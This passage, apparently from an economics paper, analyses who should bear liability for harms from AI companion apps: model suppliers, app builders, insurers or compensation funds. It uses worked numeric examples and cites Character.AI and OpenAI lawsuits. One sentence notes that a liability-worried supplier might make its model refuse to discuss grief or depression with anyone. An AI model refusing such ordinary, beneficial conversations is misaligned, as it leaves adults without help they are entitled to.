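Suppose a companion app has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm over the next year, for an expected harm of $10 million. The model supplier can spend $2 million retraining its model to respond better to users in crisis, which cuts the chance by 6 percentage points and the expected harm by $6 million. The app builder can spend $500,000 on an alert and a human reviewer, which cuts the chance by 2 points and the expected harm by $2 million. Each measure costs less than the harm it prevents, so both are worth buying. The supplier can pay any judgment, but the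 builder has only $10 million.

### When only the app builder is liable

The builder can lose at most 10 million, even if a court awards the victims 100 million. Its own alert would therefore save it only 2 percent of 10 million, or 0.2 million, but would cost 0.5 million. Paying the supplier to retrain the model would save it 0.6 million but cost at least 2 million. The builder buys neither, so the chance of harm stays at 10 percent.

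*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that firms unable to pay for all the harm they might cause treat any liability above their assets as equal to their assets. They spend too little on care and take up activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is a utility with 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, an app builder that expects to pay 1 million dollars a year in damages will launch any app that earns more than that, even if the expected harm is 10 million.

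A richer builder would buy both measures. With 100 million dollars, it would install the alert and offer the supplier up to 6 million for retraining that costs 2 million. Even 34 million in assets would be enough to make both measures worthwhile. Ronald Coase argued in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that if the parties can bargain easily, they will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them the law makes liable. But his argument requires everyone affected to take part in the bargain, and a teenager talking to a character doesn't know the odds of harm and can't negotiate with the supplier.

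Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful firm escapes liability altogether. If a court would regard the alert as sufficient care, the builder would spend 0.5 million on it to avoid an expected 1 million in damages. But if the supplier has already retrained its model, the chance of harm is only 4 percent, and the expected damages fall to 0.4 million. The builder then skips the alert, so a safer model can make an app builder with few assets less careful.

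### When the supplier owes what the builder cannot pay

If the supplier must pay the 90 million dollars that the builder can't, retraining costs the supplier 2 million and saves it 5.4 million in expected damages. The alert costs 0.5 million and saves the supplier 1.8 million. The supplier will therefore retrain its model and either pay for the builder's alert or make the alert a condition of access.

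| What the firms do | Chance of harm | Cost of measures (millions) | Supplier's expected damages (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Alert only | 8% | 0.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Retraining only | 4% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Both | 2% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The last row also gives the minimum fee the supplier will accept from a customer, after subtracting the ordinary cost of running the model. The minimum is 4.3 million dollars if the supplier pays for both measures, and 3.8 million if the builder pays for the alert. It would be lower if the same retraining made other customers' apps safer too, because the supplier could spread the 2 million retraining cost among them.

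Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. No single firm fits that description in this example. The builder's alert costs less per percentage point than the supplier's retraining, but it removes only 2 points. A court looking for one cheapest avoider might choose the builder and lose the larger improvement from retraining. The better reason to make the supplier liable is that it can afford both measures and, because it controls access to the model, can insist that the builder add the alert.

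In "Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others" (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier asked whether a manufacturer should pay when a customer uses its product to injure someone else. They found that making only customers liable is more efficient if customers can pay for the harm. If customers have limited assets and are otherwise alike, the best rule makes the manufacturer pay the shortfall. For persona apps, the app builder is the customer and the user is the person injured.

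App builders differ in practice, which weakens the argument. Hay and Spier showed that when customers differ in wealth or in how much harm they are likely to cause, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall can distort prices and product design, and customer-only liability may work better. A model supplier that can't tell a reckless companion app from a careful one must charge both for the average risk, so the careful builder helps pay for the reckless one's accidents. Sign-up questions like Anthropic's would help, but some customers would lie.

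Several liability gives a stranger result, in which the supplier may pay for the builder's small safety measure but skip its own large one. If the law fixes the supplier's share at 30 percent, or 30 million dollars, retraining would save the supplier 1.8 million but cost 2 million, while the alert would save it 0.6 million and cost 0.5 million. The supplier would then pay for retraining only if the builder contributed at least 0.2 million. The builder would gain 0.6 million from the retraining, so they might well agree, but only if they negotiated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the general point that firms using AI check it too little whenever they bear only part of the social cost of its failures.

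### When the supplier cannot see what the builder does

A supplier can require a builder to install an alert only if it can tell whether the builder has done so. Economists have studied a similar problem with banks that lend to polluters. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found that making lenders more liable can increase accidents.

When a lender or supplier recovers its liability costs by charging the builder more, the builder can have less reason to spend on safety. Suppose the supplier covers its risk by charging the builder an extra 4 million dollars at the end of the year, which the builder can pay only if no disaster has bankrupted it. The builder then keeps 6 million in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Because it has less to lose than before, the alert is worth only 0.12 million to it instead of 0.2 million. If the supplier can't check for the alert, its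 higher price makes the builder even less careful.

Pitchford concluded that partial liability for the lender was the most efficient rule. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997), by Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont, also favoured partial liability if the borrower can hide its risks or carelessness, but full liability if the bank knows everything about its borrower. In a 2001 reply to critics, Pitchford accepted that the perverse effect is weaker when the creditor has deep pockets and bargaining power.

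Large model suppliers usually have both, and one that sells online access can monitor its customers and cut them off more easily than a bank can. These are good reasons to make such a supplier more liable than a lender. They don't apply to an investor who sees only quarterly accounts, or to a publisher of open weights.

Firms may also respond by changing whom they work with. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) studied the oil industry after the *Exxon Valdez* spill had increased liability. Oil companies contracted out less, although one might have expected them to shift dangerous work to nearly insolvent contractors. A contractor with little to lose takes less care, and the resulting accidents can cost the hiring company more than contracting out saves. A model supplier might similarly drop small startups and offer only its own companion, as Eric Goldman feared after the *Garcia*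 ruling, though that could improve safety.

### Bargaining over safety

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer of general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it. The two first agree how to split the revenue, which depends on the technology's final level of performance. The developer then pays to bring the technology to an initial level, and the specialist pays to improve it further. In one illustration, the developer gets 80 percent of revenue and reaches level 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue is then 25, of which the developer gets 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

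In the model, the developer and the specialist usually share both revenue and work, even if their costs are very different. A developer that could dictate terms would still leave the specialist some revenue when the specialist can improve the product at lower cost. If the specialist's costs are half the developer's, the developer profits most by keeping two thirds of the revenue. The model leaves out accidents, victims and damages, so it covers only how firms divide work that customers pay for.

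In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari added safety and a regulator. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the product's final safety level, *s*. The model supplier first brings safety to *s*₀, and the app builder then raises it to *s*. If the supplier's share of revenue is δ, their profits are:

- supplier: δ*rs* − *c*₀*s*₀²
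- app builder: (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *s*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Everyone knows the costs. A firm drops out if it can't make a profit while meeting the regulator's standard.

If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue evenly, each firm contributes 0.25 without regulation, for a final safety level of 0.50. If the regulator requires 0.49 from the app builder alone, the supplier stops spending on safety because it knows the builder must reach 0.49 anyway. Safety falls to 0.49, all of it contributed by the builder. The supplier's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the builder's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. By the same formulas, a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38.

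Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak standard backfires in this way whenever the firms share revenue and only the app builder is regulated. Regulating both firms can work much better: if the supplier must reach 0.5 and the builder 1, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Without regulation, each firm would have liked to invest more if the other did too, but neither could trust the other to do so.

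California's SB 243 resembles the kind of rule that backfires, because it puts its duties on the operator. But that prediction assumes that customers pay more for every improvement in safety, which is doubtful for companion apps. Damages also work differently from a regulatory minimum. Under strict liability, a builder owes damages for harm however safe its app is, so the supplier can't be sure the builder will do the rest of the safety work. Negligence is closer to a regulatory minimum, because a builder can stop once it has taken reasonable care.

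In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a minimum safety standard for either an AI supplier or the firms it serves never reduces total spending on safety. A strict standard may drive firms out of the market, however. The supplier serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. It pays for safety training first, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. More training data reduces accidents, though the supplier's general data helps less than data from the firm's own business.

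But Tsoy also found that the supplier may spend too little even when its customers want a safer model. It pays for the training before it negotiates the fee, so customers can keep much of the benefit. In the 100 million dollar example, retraining is worth 6 million to a solvent builder. If the supplier can get only a quarter of that, it would receive 1.5 million for work that costs 2 million, so it won't retrain the model. Coase's bargain can therefore fail even between two rich companies, unless they sign a contract before the work begins.

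Tsoy's result on liability is closest to Coase. If the law moves existing liability from the customers to the supplier, safety spending doesn't change, because the supplier raises its fees to match. With a solvent builder and both measures in place, moving half of the $100 million liability would raise the fee by $1 million and cut the builder's expected damages by the same amount. New liability has mixed effects because it makes safety more valuable but leaves less profit to pay for it.

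Tsoy's model assumes that every firm can pay for its accidents, and it excludes catastrophic risks. When a builder can't pay the full damages, moving liability to the supplier does more than change who pays, because nobody was going to pay the rest. This is largely why Tsoy's result is a poor guide to small companion apps, though it may be a good guide to Snap or Mattel.

### What companies changed after the lawsuits

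Character.AI changed its product after families sued. On the day Megan Garcia filed her case in October 2024, the company announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line. That December, after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. On 29 October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day. It also said it would introduce age checks.

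OpenAI moved quickly too. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company on 26 August 2025. About a week later it promised parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. Parents could link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off its memory and get a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI also said it would estimate users' ages and stop discussing suicide with teenagers, even in fiction.

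These changes can't all be credited to liability, because other pressures arrived at the same time. Character.AI's October 2025 announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. In the seven weeks before it, California enacted SB 243, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies that offer chatbots, including Character.AI and OpenAI. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate ages on the day that bereaved parents, including Raine's father, testified in the Senate.

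The lawsuits helped create much of that pressure. A complaint puts a child's chat logs on the public record, reporters quote them, and legislators then invite the parents to testify. Even a suit the family would have lost can have this effect. Publicity can also prompt a company to act without a suit. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma bear within days of a consumer group's report. The timing of the changes therefore can't show how much safety improves for each dollar of expected damages.

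These cases also provide very little evidence about suppliers. ChatGPT has no separate model supplier, so nobody had to decide which firm should pay for the new controls. Character.AI's changes concerned its own app, and Google hasn't disclosed whether Garcia's suit led it to treat cloud customers or licensees differently. A good study would need a comparison group like the one Galasso and Luo had for implants. European countries will start applying the new product liability rules at different times, which might provide one, although suppliers tend to release the same model across the EU.

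Insurers' behaviour is somewhat easier to interpret, because they care mainly about what they may have to pay. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These moves are evidence that insurers take the legal risk seriously and find it hard to price, but not that AI products became safer.

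### Refused customers and open weights

Making suppliers liable could force useful apps to close. Suppose an app earns 3 million dollars a year before paying for the two safety measures and the remaining expected harm, which together cost 4.5 million. Its users value it at 5 million more than they pay, so it is worth 8 million in total, more than those costs. But the firms can't collect the users' extra 5 million, so the supplier refuses to serve the app's builder and the app closes.

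Court errors make this worse. Some users of any large app will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to it, and a jury may not be able to tell which deaths the app caused. If courts awarded $200 million on average for $100 million of harm, the supplier's minimum fee would rise from $4.3 million to $6.3 million. A worried supplier might also make its model refuse to discuss grief or depression with anyone, including adults who benefit from such conversations.

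Still, some refusals are desirable. An app probably shouldn't operate if it can't cover the cost of reasonable precautions and the remaining harm, unless its users get much more from it than they pay. Under app-only liability, the same builder would have launched an app worth 1.5 million dollars with an expected harm of 10 million dollars.

A builder that the supplier turns away may also download an open-weight model. If that model is as risky as the supplier's was before retraining, the chance of harm goes back to 10 percent and the victims are no better off than under app-only liability. If it is riskier, with say a 14 percent chance of causing the harm, the victims are worse off, because each app that switches becomes 4 percentage points more dangerous than under app-only liability. Apps that stay with the supplier become 8 points safer, so supplier liability would still reduce total harm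 as long as fewer than two thirds of the apps left.

Nobody knows what share of builders would switch to open-weight models. Running one takes more engineering work, but Character.AI moved to such models to save money, so some builders will leave their suppliers whatever the law does. In Tsoy's economic model, the mere availability of an open-weight model lowers the supplier's fees without changing safety spending, but when firms actually switch, total safety spending generally falls because they lose the benefit of the supplier's continuing work.

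Partial liability, which Pitchford favoured for lenders, would reduce these problems. The supplier would buy both measures even if its liability were capped at 34 million dollars instead of the full 90 million. Retraining would save it slightly more than 2 million, and the alert would save it 0.68 million at a cost of 0.5 million. Its minimum fee would fall to about 3.2 million. But legislators would have to guess the right cap, and after a disaster the victims would collect only 44 million of their 100 million dollars in losses.

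### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance could produce the same precautions without making the supplier liable. If the builder had to carry 100 million dollars of cover, a fair premium would be 10 million a year, equal to all its assets. The alert would cut the premium by 2 million and retraining would cut it by 6 million, so the builder would want to buy both. Its total bill for the precautions and the remaining premium would be 4.5 million.

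The builder wouldn't buy that cover voluntarily. As Shavell explained, a firm with few assets pays mostly to insure losses that would otherwise fall on other people, which here would be nine tenths of the premium. The scheme also works only if the insurer can see whether the builder has taken precautions. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the alert, and the insured builder has even less reason to install it.

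A minimum asset requirement is another option, and in the example 34 million dollars would be enough. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that both asset and insurance requirements can exclude firms that have few assets but do worthwhile work. Because insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies, a strict insurance mandate might amount to a ban on small persona apps.

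*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than they cause by making customers less careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. Insurers can inspect customers, set conditions and charge riskier firms more. They can also pay for research that no single firm would fund because its competitors could copy the results. Car insurers did this when they set up a crash-testing institute.

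Trout expects insurers to add less when products injure their own customers, as most harmful persona apps would, because buyers can often punish a dangerous product by going elsewhere. Trout instead recommends compulsory insurance against rare catastrophes for a few major AI developers. But Trout also notes that companies take less care when customers can't judge a product's safety. A child can barely judge the safety of a companion app, so insurers may be more useful here than Trout's general rule suggests.

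Compensation funds pay victims without requiring a solvent defendant. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, describes an American pollution fund that pays when the polluter is insolvent or can't be identified. A similar fund could help a child injured by a toy whose maker can't be traced. The United States also compensates people injured by vaccines from a fund supported by a small tax on each dose. Hilbert points to environmental and vaccine law as models for AI.

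A fund does not by itself prevent accidents. If every app paid the same levy, neither the alert nor the retraining would reduce the builder's bill, and the chance of harm would remain 10 percent. Covering the builder's unpaid 90 million dollars would then cost the fund an average of 9 million a year for this one app.

A fund would cost much less if the supplier were also partly liable. With the supplier's liability capped at 34 million dollars and both measures in place, the fund would face a 2 percent chance of paying 56 million, an expected cost of about 1.1 million a year. If the supplier had to pay that amount for each such customer, its minimum fee would return to 4.3 million and it would refuse the same apps as before. A small levy on all AI model use would avoid this, but people who use AI to write code or translate letters would then subsidise companion apps.
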